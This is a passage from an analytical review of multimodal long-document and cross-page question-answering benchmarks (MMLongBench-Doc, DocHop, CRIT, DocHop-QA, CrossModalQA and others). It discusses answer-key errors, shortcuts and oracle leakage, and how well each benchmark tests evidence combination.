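Reading a whole document can work better than searching it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.6% inside SimpleDoc, an agent that gathers retrieved pages step by step, and 63.3% when given the whole document. A retriever can easily miss relevant pages. In Kim's tests on MMLongBench-Doc, the best of five retrieval methods placed 78% of the gold pages among its top five results.

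Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of DocFS one at a time. Qwen3.5-Plus's score fell from 71.6% to 66.3% without the index and relation files, and to almost the same level without the image descriptions, the corrections to headings and tables, or the command that lists a folder. The first drop therefore isn't good evidence that the links between sections help the model combine them. Removing keyword search lowered the score most, to 62.0%, which is below the score for whole-document reading. The parts may depend on one another, but these results can't show whether any of them helps with cross-page questions in particular.

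### Errors in the answer key

A score of 66.6% is slightly above the human experts' 65.8%, but neither figure is fully reliable because some of the expected answers are wrong. Veselka (2026) released a corrected version, MMLBD-C, in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*. A model compared each question and answer with the document and flagged 342 of 1,091 examples as possibly inconsistent. Veselka reviewed these by hand, changed 251 and removed 16, which together make up almost a quarter of the benchmark.

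Many of the changes were small, such as a question about how Amazon recognises "least cost" that should have read "lease cost". Others would have cost a careful model points:

- Ten questions came with the wrong document. One asked about the health effects of air pollution in India and Thailand, and its document was about digital marketing.
- The answer key marked a question about how often survey respondents used the internet as unanswerable, although the document gives the figure.
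- One question asked for all sections that discuss the experiment setup, and the expected list left out the methodology section.

MMLBD-C also accepts "none" or "0" for "not answerable" where they mean the same thing. The second error in the list penalises a model that finds the figure and rewards one that gives up.

Veselka reports that models generally score higher on the corrected version than on the original, and that the two sets of scores are highly correlated. The corrections therefore seem to affect the scores more than the ranking of models. They may be incomplete, because Veselka reviewed only the flagged examples, and the other 749 could contain errors that the flagging model missed.

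Small changes to the input can raise a score as much as a new method. When Veselka added explicit page numbers to the documents in training and testing, the score on MMLBD-C rose by 2.8 points, which is about the size of DocFS's lead over DocLens.

The number of questions also varies between releases. The first version of *MMLongBench-Doc* had 1,062 questions about 130 documents. The published paper has 1,082 about 135, and the project page, *MMLongBench Doc*, gives 1,091, the number Veselka started from. One table in the published paper puts the cross-page share at 33.0% instead of 33.7%, which would raise the highest possible score without any correct cross-page answers from 66.3% to 67.0%. These differences matter little overall, but a one-point difference between two papers' scores may come from the versions they used.

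*MMLongBench* (2025), a separate suite with a nearly identical name, is a much bigger source of confusion. Its 13,331 examples cover natural and synthetic images and five kinds of task, including retrieval-augmented answering and learning from many examples in the prompt. Scores on it are much higher. One of Veselka's versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 VL scored 57.3 on MMLBD-C and 73.8 on MMLongBench. A version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 42.7 and 69.3. Anyone who mistook the MMLongBench score for a result on long PDFs would greatly overestimate how well the model handles them.

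### Taking the evidence away

The unanswerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc ask for information that was never in the document. *Knowing When Not to Answer* instead starts with answerable questions and damages the evidence for them. Its test has 837 answerable and 689 unanswerable items. Models receive only the evidence pages, so they don't have to search a long document.

With an ordinary prompt that did not invite the model to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 17.0% of the unanswerable items, Qwen2.5-VL-32B 3.6% and GPT-5 2.0%. A second prompt warned that mistakes would have terrible consequences, including prison for the user, and told the model to write "I Don't Know" if it was unsure. The rates rose to 71.2%, 37.9% and 53.5%. Accuracy on the answerable items fell only slightly, by 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for GPT-5. The models could evidently detect many of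 the unanswerable items but didn't decline to answer them unless the prompt pushed them to.

How often they declined also depended on the kind of damage. The study breaks this down for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning:

| What was wrong with the item | Items | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence hidden, masked or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |
| Numbers or table columns corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
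| Question or table altered so that no answer follows | 54 | 64.8% |
| A contradictory note added to intact evidence | 85 | 37.6% |

The first row includes the test closest to composition, which removes half of a question's evidence pages and half the area of the rest. So when half of the cross-page evidence is gone, a model with an ordinary prompt will probably answer anyway, while a model with a strong warning will usually decline. The study does not report a separate rate for removed pages, because the row combines them with masks and blurred figures. A removed page is also easier to notice than a wrong number on a page that looks complete.

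The study's filter limits what it can show about shortcuts. Two vision-language models checked each damaged item, and if both could still give a justified answer, the pipeline tried another change and eventually discarded the item. This is sensible for a test of refusal, but it removes cross-page questions that models can still answer with half the pages missing, which are the kind that would reveal a retrieval shortcut. About 17% of the items made from MMLongBench-Doc were discarded across all kinds of damage, and it would be useful to know how many of these were cross-page questions with a page hidden.

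Adding a second model to check each answer made refusals more frequent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair declined up to 95.2% of the unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from about 65% to 46%. These changes would lower the overall score on a benchmark where a fifth of the questions are unanswerable, but could raise it if that share were larger, without any change in how well the model combines pages.

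### The ICDAR 2026 competition

The competition that Llabrés and colleagues ran in early 2026 provides a second measure of how well systems perform. Its test set has 160 questions, 20 for each of eight types of document: business reports, scientific papers, slides, posters, maps, comics, infographics and engineering drawings. Only about 6% are unanswerable, so a model gains little by refusing. A program scores the answers by fixed rules and allows only small differences in spelling.

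| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Winning ensemble of several models | 60.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with document-parsing tools | 46.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a retrieval agent | 43.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 37.50% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.88% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 25.63% |

The organisers ran the single models in March 2026. The winning system parses each document's layout, runs several models on the document, and uses a final model to resolve differences between their outputs. It gives more weight to the OCR for text-heavy documents and to the models with the best visual recognition for pictures.

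These scores are much lower than those on MMLongBench-Doc, but the difference can't all be attributed to composition. One sample question, about an exhibition map, asks for the last stand a visitor would reach by walking north along the main avenue from stand 30. The model has to make four hops on a single sheet: find the stand, work out which way is north, follow the avenue to its end, and look up the last number in the legend. The correct answer is the City of Sacramento Water Department, but GPT-5.4 answered "Farm and Road Machinery" and Gemini 3 Pro answered "Main Entrance". Either model could have gone wrong at any hop, including by misreading a small number.

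Other questions do require more than one page. To answer one about a comic book, the model has to find the page with a murder, track the places named in the captions up to that point, and give the last state before the one where the murder happens. Llabrés and colleagues report accuracy by document type, not by the number of pages needed, so the results don't show how much harder multi-page questions are. The top systems did best on business reports, scientific papers and slides, which are also the types most similar to the documents in MMLongBench-Doc. Nearly every system struggled with maps.

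There are 160 questions, so each is worth 0.6 points. GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5.4 is two questions, which means very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 more questions right with the parsing tools, and the winning ensemble got 36 more right than Gemini alone.

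## Figure questions that can be answered from the text

A model can sometimes answer a question about a chart without seeing the chart, because documents often describe their own figures. For example, the highest value in a chart may also appear in a caption or in a paragraph on the next page. This shortcut, which the summary sentence on page 2 of the invented annual report also allows, can undermine benchmark questions that are meant to require combining a figure with the text around it.

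### Two sets of questions about the same pages

Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, measured how much this shortcut affects scores. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from material a search has found. They took 1,000 scientific pages from the PubLayNet collection and used OCR to make the text and tables searchable. They also kept every figure and table as a separate image and had GPT-4o write a short description of each, which they call a caption.

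Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote 35 caption-answerable questions from GPT-4o's captions and 35 pixel-only questions from the images. A program found the expected answer in the caption for 25 of the 34 caption-answerable questions with an available reference answer, and for none of the 35 pixel-only questions.

Four low-priced models answered both sets under two conditions. In the text-only condition they received three text passages, and in the multimodal condition they also received the search's top-ranked image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number out of 35 in brackets.

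| Model | Caption-answerable, text only | Caption-answerable, with image | Pixel-only, text only | Pixel-only, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 (7) | 37.1 (13) | 0 | 8.6 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.0 (7) | 31.4 (11) | 0 | 5.7 (2) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3 (5) | 25.7 (9) | 0 | 11.4 (4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1 (6) | 25.7 (9) | 0 | 8.6 (3) |

The multimodal systems would therefore score 26% to 37% on a benchmark made only of questions that can be answered from captions, although the same models could score 14% to 20% without any image. The images added three to six correct answers in the first set and two to four in the second, a much smaller difference than the totals suggest.

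These sets are so small that one question is worth almost three percentage points. The scores of zero are also uncertain, because a system that is right 8% of the time would still score zero on 35 questions about one time in twenty.

The two sets share the same pages, search and models, but they differ in more than the leak. In the pixel-only set, 23 of the 35 answers are values from table cells, compared with one in the other set, and small numbers in a dense table may be harder to find and read. Jonah and colleagues had also run OCR on the tables, so many of those values should have been in the searchable text. The text system's zero scores show that it could not answer these questions, but they don't show that no text system could.

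A simpler explanation for the low multimodal scores is that the search usually retrieved the wrong image. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, ranked the right image first for only 8 of the 35 pixel-only questions (22.9%). Since the models received only the top image, 0.229 was in practice the highest accuracy they could reach. In the other 27 cases they received the wrong image, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model can't read charts. The models answered two to four of a possible eight questions correctly, and the larger GPT-4o answered five. An oracle condition, in which the models are given the right image, would measure their chart reading much better.

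### Answers in the prose of SPIQA papers

A caption check alone would miss answers in the body of a paper. Pramanick, Chellappa and Venugopalan (2024) built *SPIQA*, a dataset of 270,000 questions about figures and tables in computer science papers, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro write nearly all of them. For each question, they gave the model one figure or table and the passages that refer to it. Those passages helped it write sensible questions but could also contain the answers. Reviewers of the main test set, which has 666 questions, discarded any based entirely on the passage, but they could have missed some whose answers also appear in the text.

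Models scored higher when Pramanick and colleagues gave them the full text of the paper as well as its figures and tables. On a 100-point scale based on whether GPT-4o considers two answers equivalent, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 53.5 to 61.8 and GPT-4o's from 64.0 to 65.9. The text may have explained the figures or stated the answers directly, and we can't tell which from the total scores.

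Jonah and colleagues searched captions and paper text directly for the answers to figure questions. They used 100 SPIQA papers and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 35 new questions from the images, so all of them should have been answerable only from the images. But five answers appeared in the captions and four more in the text of the papers, so about a quarter of the questions could be answered from text.

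On the remaining 26 questions, the text-only systems still got two or three right, and the multimodal systems got zero to two. Jonah and colleagues suggest that the models remembered these widely available papers, though two correct answers could also be luck.

Their results on HotpotQA are stronger evidence that models can answer correctly without complete evidence. The search found both gold articles for only 22% of 50 bridge questions. The four models still answered 34.6% of the questions where it missed at least one, and these were more than half of all their correct answers. Memory or the one-paragraph shortcut that Min and colleagues found could explain this. On multi-hop questions about PubLayNet pages, the models never answered correctly when some of the evidence was missing.

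### A text search that leads to the picture

Text can also help a system find a picture that the text can't replace. *UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to search 70,000 PDF pages from eight fields, such as law and healthcare. Its 1,600 questions divide equally into those that need text, an image, both, or a table. A language model scores each answer's completeness, which is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the system's answer.

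GPT-4.1 wrote the answers in every system below. The text system searched only text passages. The two joint systems each put passages and page images into one index, using a model that represents both in the same way (voyage-multimodal-3 or GME-Qwen2-VL-7B). The fusion system searched passages and page images separately and passed both sets of results to GPT-4.1.

| System | All questions | Text questions | Image questions |
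|---|---|---|---|
| Page images only | 52.7 | 58.8 | 48.6 |
| Text | 61.9 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Joint, Voyage | 63.7 | 77.7 | 46.5 |
| Joint, GME | 63.9 | 77.1 | 46.2 |
| Fusion | 65.4 | 69.5 | 61.9 |

Overall, the text system did slightly worse than the joint systems, but it beat both in the fields of education, law and customer relationship management. More surprisingly, it also beat both by about 15 points on questions that need an image. The paper's introduction gives different averages, 65.3 for text and 64.1 for joint search, which would put text ahead overall. The table's figures are probably the right ones, because they match the averages of the scores for the eight fields.

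The result on image questions is less surprising than it sounds, because the system that Peng and colleagues call text-only also gave GPT-4.1 images. When their software parsed a PDF, it put a marker and the caption in the text wherever there was a figure or table. The system searched only this text, but if it found a passage with a marker, GPT-4.1 received both the passage and the linked image.

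The joint system with GME ranked 91% of the evidence for image questions in its top ten results, compared with 72% for text search, but it gave less complete answers. Peng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 works better with passages and separate images than with whole pages as images. Their comparison is good evidence that text helps in finding figures, but it can't show whether the figures were necessary, because they didn't test any system with its images removed.

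### The same questions with text or images

In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) gave four models each document as extracted text without images, as page images, or as both. They tested each format with the full document and, in an oracle condition, with only the gold pages. The main results cover documents of up to 50 pages, because each request could include at most 50 images.

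They used 798 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 5,163 about support articles from the software company ServiceNow, where they work. These are the percentages of correct answers in the oracle condition:

| Model | Support articles, text | Support articles, images | MMLongBench-Doc, text | MMLongBench-Doc, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6 | 72.9 | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 74.1 | 64.1 | 71.1 |
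| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.2 | 68.3 | 52.7 | 63.4 |

Every model scored higher with page images than with extracted text. Images also led when the models were given full documents, by an average of 7 points on the support articles and 8.5 on MMLongBench-Doc. Pottanigari and colleagues acknowledge that OCR errors may explain some of the lead. Adding the extracted text to the page images helped the GPT models on the support articles but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on full MMLongBench-Doc documents.

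The accuracy results are not split by type of evidence, but the two collections contain very different mixes of it. Annotators marked 93.6% of the questions about support articles as needing visual evidence or a mix of text and visuals. In MMLongBench-Doc, plain text is part of the evidence for 35% of the answerable questions. In the oracle condition, removing the images lowered accuracy by almost the same average amount in both collections, 9.7 and 9.5 points. The loss should have been much larger on the support articles if the labels showed when a model needs an image.

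With text alone, the models correctly answered an average of 61.1% of the questions about support articles. Only 6.3% of the questions were marked as textual, so even if the models got all of those right, they must also have correctly answered at least 58% of the questions marked as visual or mixed. Many of these articles contain screenshots, and OCR can read the words on a button, so a model can use evidence as text even when the annotator correctly marked it as being in a picture.

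This doesn't mean that the models ignore images. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the support articles, exactly one of the two forms gave a correct answer on 20.4% of the questions. Together with the two accuracies, this gives an approximate breakdown:

- 58% correct with either text or images
- 16% correct only with images
- 4% correct only with text
- 22% correct with neither

For the first group, success with text shows that the model did not need the image, but not whether it can use images. The same model also answered these questions from page images, but it may have done so by reading the words on the page, so the 16% is better evidence that it can use visual information.

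### DocHop: instructions in the text, values in the charts

A better test of combination would use questions where the text and the image each lack something. *DocHop* (Yu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the machine learning conference ICML, has 1,876 such questions about images of document pages. Each page has a narrative and several charts. The narrative defines a label through a series of conditions, and the charts contain the numbers. The model has to work out which items the label covers, find their values in the charts and combine them. (*DocHop-QA* (2025) is a different benchmark, with evidence from scientific articles.)

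An invented question in the same style concerns a bus company with four depots. According to the narrative, a depot has priority if it opened before 2010 and has no roof. Ashby, Corley and Dunmore opened before 2010, while Elton opened in 2015, and only Corley has a roof. Two bar charts on the page show the number of breakdowns:

| Depot | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
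| Ashby | 12 | 8 |
| Corley | 20 | 11 |
| Dunmore | 9 | 14 |
| Elton | 15 | 7 |

The question is how many breakdowns the priority depots had during the year. The narrative leaves only Ashby and Dunmore as priority depots, so the answer is 12 + 8 + 9 + 14 = 43. The breakdown figures appear only in the charts, but without the text there are 15 possible groups of depots, each with a different total.

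A wrong answer to this kind of question can show which mistake the model made. A model that adds up every bar gets 96, one that overlooks the condition about the roof gets 74, and one that stops after the first chart gets 21. But a model that misreads a bar can produce almost any number, so the final answer doesn't always identify the mistake.

The best model scored 60.18% on *DocHop*, while human annotators scored over 90%. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning did better than others, but accuracy fell as questions required more steps or pages contained more charts. More charts also mean more bars to misread, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to difficulty combining evidence. The pages are synthetic, and a program generates the logic of each question first. This gives good control over what each source contains, but real reports tend to repeat their important numbers in the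 prose.

### CRIT: questions from a graph of text and images

*CRIT* (Sung, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from a graph whose nodes are people, objects or ideas and whose links are the relations between them. Some nodes come from images and others from text. In the main example, one passage mentions that a student called Elara Myles studies digital autonomy, another describes a laptop as a symbol of digital autonomy, and a photograph shows that the laptop is silver. The question asks for the colour of the object that symbolises what she studies.

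For photographs, the process has four main steps:

1. Take a set of photographs for which people have already listed the objects and their relations.
2. Have a language model invent further entities that connect the photographs, and write passages about them that leave out details visible only in the images.
3. Choose a chain of links that includes both text and image nodes and ends in an image.
4. Have the model write a question that requires the whole chain but does not name the steps in between.

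CRIT also has questions about video frames and about scientific papers from SPIQA. The text of a paper can reveal what its figures show, so Sung and colleagues use a model to extract what a paragraph says about a figure. Software then deletes the sentences that closely repeat the extracted information.

A final automatic filter gave three language models only the text facts or only the image facts. It discarded a question if all three could answer it from one kind alone, so questions that only two could answer this way stayed in. People then checked the test questions and kept 41%, mostly rejecting those with subjective answers or more than one valid answer.

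These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected one:

| Model | Photographs | Video frames | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 32.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.4 | 30.6 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking 32B | 43.1 | 37.2 | 8.4 |

Sung and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the images on CRIT and three older benchmarks: MultimodalQA, which has questions about Wikipedia text, tables and images, and SPIQA and VEGA, which are about scientific papers. The scores for SPIQA and VEGA measure how much of the wording matches the reference answer, so the two scores in each row can be compared only with each other.

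| Benchmark | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| CRIT | 28.0 | 10.5 |
| MultimodalQA | 48.8 | 42.9 |
| SPIQA | 17.3 | 11.8 |
| VEGA | 40.1 | 40.3 |

GPT-4o evidently uses images when the answer depends on them, since it loses more than half of its score on CRIT when they are removed. On VEGA it does just as well without images, so VEGA mostly fails to test whether a model can use them.

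CRIT has not removed every shortcut either. GPT-4o still got 10.5% right without the images. This may be partly because some answers are easy to guess from the text. In the question about Elara Myles, for example, a model that has worked out from the text that the object is a laptop can reasonably guess that its color is silver.

In a sample of 75 wrong answers from GPT-4o, 55% occurred before the model had to combine evidence, because it failed to locate that evidence, for example by choosing the wrong image or paragraph. Mistakes in the final reasoning, after the model had gathered the right information, were the least common.

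Longer chains did not consistently lower scores, unlike on *DocHop*. GPT-4o scored 28.4% on two-hop questions and 32.5% on five-hop questions. Sung and colleagues explain that the extra hops are usually in the text, which the models handle well. The mix of questions also matters, since a quarter of the two-hop questions but none of the five-hop questions are about scientific papers, by far the hardest of the three sources.

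## DocHop-QA and CrossModalQA: evidence held in separate documents

A doctor who wants to compare two treatments may have to read two papers, neither of which mentions the other. Cross-document benchmarks test whether a model can do the same. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of search agents, accuracy was higher on cross-document questions (75.7%) than on cross-page questions about a single document (61.2%), so cross-document questions aren't necessarily harder. Some can also be answered without both documents. DocHop-QA and CrossModalQA report tests meant to show that their questions need all the evidence, but neither test is conclusive.

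### Pairs of medical articles

HotpotQA's questions draw on Wikipedia articles connected by hyperlinks. Park, Pyeon and colleagues created *DocHop-QA*, first posted in August 2025, to provide questions about articles without such links. They took about two million articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and paired those that shared a keyword and had similar titles and abstracts. They produced 11,379 questions from around 20,000 pairs.

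The questions follow 11 templates, or "question concepts". One covers the main challenges in an area and how a method can address them. For most templates, a small language model read the abstracts of both articles and filled in the blanks. In one example, the first abstract is about anaemia in chronic disease and the second is about drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. The resulting question is about the main challenges in iron availability in cancer-related anaemia and how these drugs can address them.

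About three-quarters of the questions are fan-outs answered from paragraphs. For these, a program scored each subsection of the two articles by its similarity to the question and marked the top five as evidence. GPT-4.1 then wrote a reference answer from the marked passages, and three of the paper's authors checked the answer against those passages.

The remaining questions involve tables and are meant to require a chain of steps. Most start from a table in a systematic review, follow a citation in it to another study, and ask about that study. So about 17% of all the questions use an explicit link between articles, even though there are no hyperlinks.

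The procedure for the fan-outs doesn't require the five passages to come from both articles. Park and colleagues also had a language model grade the quality of the questions. One sample question in its instructions compares epigenetic mechanisms in lung cancer with health disparities among Arab Americans, but all five passages for that question are about lung cancer. For the question about anaemia, the second article alone may well contain the answers to both halves, because a paper about a drug usually begins with an explanation of the condition the drug treats.

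*Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) criticises "trivial connections" in synthetic multi-hop benchmarks generally. Its own method takes a question about a named entity and replaces the name with a second question whose answer is that name, much as MuSiQue does. The reader then has to answer the second question to understand the first, which isn't necessary when two topics merely share a template.

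### Scores based on word overlap

Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, with different parts of the input:

| Input | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Text and page images | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Text only | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| Page images only | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| Question only | 6.1 | 9.6 |

BLEU measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference answer. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, even with other words in between. A correct answer in different words can score poorly, and a wrong answer on the right topic can still earn points for shared words, so neither score is a percentage of correct answers.

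A second test used 50 questions, and ROUGE-L was the only metric reported. The score was 10.2 with the question alone, 28.2 with retrieved passages and 48.5 with the gold passages (the oracle condition). Three experts with doctorates scored 58.6, which measures how closely their wording matched GPT-4.1's, not how many answers they got right. They judged 84% of the questions answerable.

The 20-point gap between scores with retrieved passages and scores with gold passages probably overstates the effect of poor search. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers from the gold passages, so a model that receives those passages gets much of the expected wording along with the facts. The measure also separates models poorly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.5, only 2.4 points more than Qwen3-VL-8B, while adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 2.6 points.

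One retriever's top five results contained 76% of the gold passages on average, but its complete-evidence recall was only 0.39. Most questions have about five gold passages, so a retriever can fail a question by including a single non-gold passage in its top five. The gold passages were themselves selected by a similarity search, so the recall score partly measures how well two searches agree. A retriever could also miss a gold passage but find the same fact elsewhere in the article.

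### What a question-only test can't detect

Park and colleagues interpret the low question-only scores as evidence that the questions require genuine aggregation. The scores are good evidence that a model can't reproduce the reference answers by guessing from the question or relying on memory. But they don't show that a model needs two documents, because the model in this test received none. One article might contain the whole answer, just as page 2 of the invented annual report does.

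This limit applies to any test that hides part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated it with a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. They replaced each premise with the correct label and included every hypothesis three times, once with each label. A model given only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, so the dataset passes the hypothesis-only test, even though the task is trivial for a model that can copy the answer from the premise.

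They found a milder version of the problem in real data. A model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard. For instance, given the word "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In similar training examples, children were smiling at a camera.

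A better test for DocHop-QA would give the model each article alone and compare the results with those for the pair. The test should remove the whole other article, not just its marked passages, because abstracts and results sections repeat each other. If the model does as well with one article as with both, the question doesn't require the other.

If removing either article lowers the score, both contribute something, but showing whether the model has to connect them would require something like the DiRe test. The grader would also have to check facts rather than wording, because removing an article removes some of the reference answer's wording too.

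For *REALHOP* (September 2026), Tao, Yuan and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests on older text datasets with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. These are the averages for the three models, in percent:

| Dataset | Correct with all evidence | Correct with only background removed | Correct with one piece of evidence removed | Correct answers lost when a piece was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
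| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

Even on MuSiQue, which Trivedi and colleagues filtered to make every hop necessary, the models usually still answered correctly without one piece of evidence. Removing evidence had even less effect on 81 selected questions from FRAMES, a dataset meant to require several sources. The models answered about 98% of these correctly, and removing a piece of evidence prevented only 7% to 8% of the correct answers.

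Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the MuSiQue questions. They replaced the names with invented ones, so that remembered facts would not help, and added complete paths to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript displayed at one museum, and Hale's nephew wrote another displayed at a different museum. A model that ignores the family relationship can't tell which museum is correct. On the rebuilt questions, removing a piece of evidence prevented 94.4% of correct answers, although the models still scored between 68.5% and 83.5% when they had all the evidence.

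In a smaller comparison of 73 questions, rewriting the names and facts raised the share of answers lost from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the wrong paths raised it to 91.3%. Many of the answers that survived in the original datasets therefore probably came from memory. As with the DiRe test, though, a surviving answer doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence when it had it.

### CrossModalQA: five paths through text and pictures

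*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images from Wikimedia Commons. The images include photographs, paintings and logos, but no document pages. The 1,863 questions contain only text, so a system has to find the right images from descriptions.

Language models extracted facts from the articles and checked that each picture showed the right thing. The result was a graph that links things to one another and to their pictures. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions from small connected parts of this graph, and rules and another model check filtered them. Cai and colleagues divide the questions by the order in which a reader needs pictures and text. The examples below are reworded from their instructions to GPT-5.4:

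| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Vision to text | Which country has the cathedral with two square towers and a rose window? |
| Text to vision | What colour is the cap in a Renaissance portrait at the National Gallery in London? |
| Vision to text to vision | What is the main colour of the logo of the hotel on the avenue linked to a building with a grand historic facade? |
| Multi-image intersection | What architectural style do a church with twin towers and a heritage building in the same city share? |
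| Image set | Which *Brassica* species have yellow flowers? |

The question about the hotel has four hops:

1. Find the picture with the grand historic facade and identify the building.
2. Find the avenue associated with that building.
3. Find the hotel on that avenue.
4. Find the hotel's logo and read its main colour.

Cai and colleagues define the number of hops as the distance in the graph from the answer to the furthest piece of evidence. Going from a picture to the thing it shows counts as one hop, so even the question about the cathedral has two. The questions average 3.5 hops, and more than 40% have at least four.

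The hop count isn't a good guide to difficulty, because it leaves out how many pieces of evidence lie at the same distance. Comparing a dozen plants may take fewer hops than finding the hotel's logo, but it requires far more pictures. GPT-4o did worse on three-hop questions than on four-hop ones, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the many image-set questions among the three-hop ones.

### Retrieval that lowers the score

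The main tests use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every expected fact and nothing unsupported. These are the percentages of correct answers closed-book and with different kinds of gold evidence:

| Path | Closed-book | Articles | Images | Articles and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision to text | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 |
| Text to vision | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
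| Vision to text to vision | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Multi-image intersection | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 |
| Image set | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| All questions | 24.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 66.1 |

The closed-book score of 37.2% on the third path is high, perhaps because a logo has only a few likely colours. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o ignores the images when it has them, since gold images doubled its score. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same point about natural language inference, where models that could have ignored the premise often used it successfully.

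GPT-4o did worse with evidence from a retrieval system than with no evidence. Its score fell from 24.3% to 19.2% with a version of mKG-RAG that searches text, to 19.0% with a version that searches images, and to 14.2% with M²RAG, which searches both. M²RAG found at least one gold item in its top five for 71% of the questions, but those five results contained only 32% of the gold items on average.

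M²RAG scored 27.5 on F1, which gives partial credit, and the closed-book model scored 27.6, so the retrieved material seems to have produced more answers that were partly right and fewer that were completely right. Cai and colleagues blame missing evidence and irrelevant results that mislead the model. GPT-4o may also have become less willing to answer from memory once it had documents to read. Adding irrelevant items to the full gold evidence would show how much harm those items do alone.

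Providing the complete gold evidence improved scores much more than using a larger answering model. The evidence raised GPT-4o mini's score from 19.8% to 58.8%, while switching to GPT-4o added 4.5 points closed-book and 7.3 points with the evidence. However, this compares perfect retrieval with a single upgrade between two 2024 models, and a newer model could make a bigger difference.

Cai and colleagues also describe multi-image retrieval and reasoning as the main bottleneck. When GPT-4o was given all the gold evidence, this was true only of image-set questions, on which it scored 29.2%. Intersection questions also involve several images, but they were the easiest of the five types, at 82.9%. Image-set questions are hard partly because the scoring is strict. A model asked to list yellow-flowered species, for example, gets no credit if it misses one. The F1 score, which gives partial credit,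 was 56.6 for these questions.

### When the gold evidence gives the answer away

On two of the paths, GPT-4o did better with gold images alone than with gold images and articles. In the hotel question, the gold images would be the picture of the building and the hotel's logo. The first three hops identify the hotel, but a model given the logo can skip them and read off the colour. Cai and colleagues call this an oracle shortcut. An oracle condition is supposed to remove only the difficulty of search, but in this question it also removes most of the reasoning, which is needed to find the right picture.

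The shortcut explains why the model doesn't need the articles, but not why adding them lowers its score, since the logo is there in both conditions. The extra text probably distracts the model. On the path that includes the hotel question, adding the articles lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.6 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 7.0.

Gold articles can create the same problem. The cathedral question is meant to test whether a system can identify a building from its appearance, but if the only article supplied is about the right cathedral, the model can find the country there without looking at a picture. Adding the images to the articles raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.6 points on questions that follow this path and 1.8 points on intersection questions.

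On each path, GPT-4o scored at most 1.8 points higher with both articles and images than with the better of the two alone. This weakens Cai and colleagues' argument that the questions require both kinds of evidence, which they base on GPT-4o's overall scores of 66.1% with both and only about 50% with either alone. The overall gap comes mostly from averaging questions that articles can answer with questions that images can answer. Sung and colleagues criticise earlier multimodal benchmarks for a similar reason, because a model can often infer the answer from one kind of evidence.

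The questions may still require both kinds of evidence in an ordinary search, where the system isn't given the right logo. To test this without making the search too hard, researchers could mix the gold images with logos of other hotels, and the gold articles with articles about other cathedrals. The added logos and articles would serve the same purpose as the rows for K1 and K2 in the invented annual report.

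## VL-DocIR: finding every page that an answer needs

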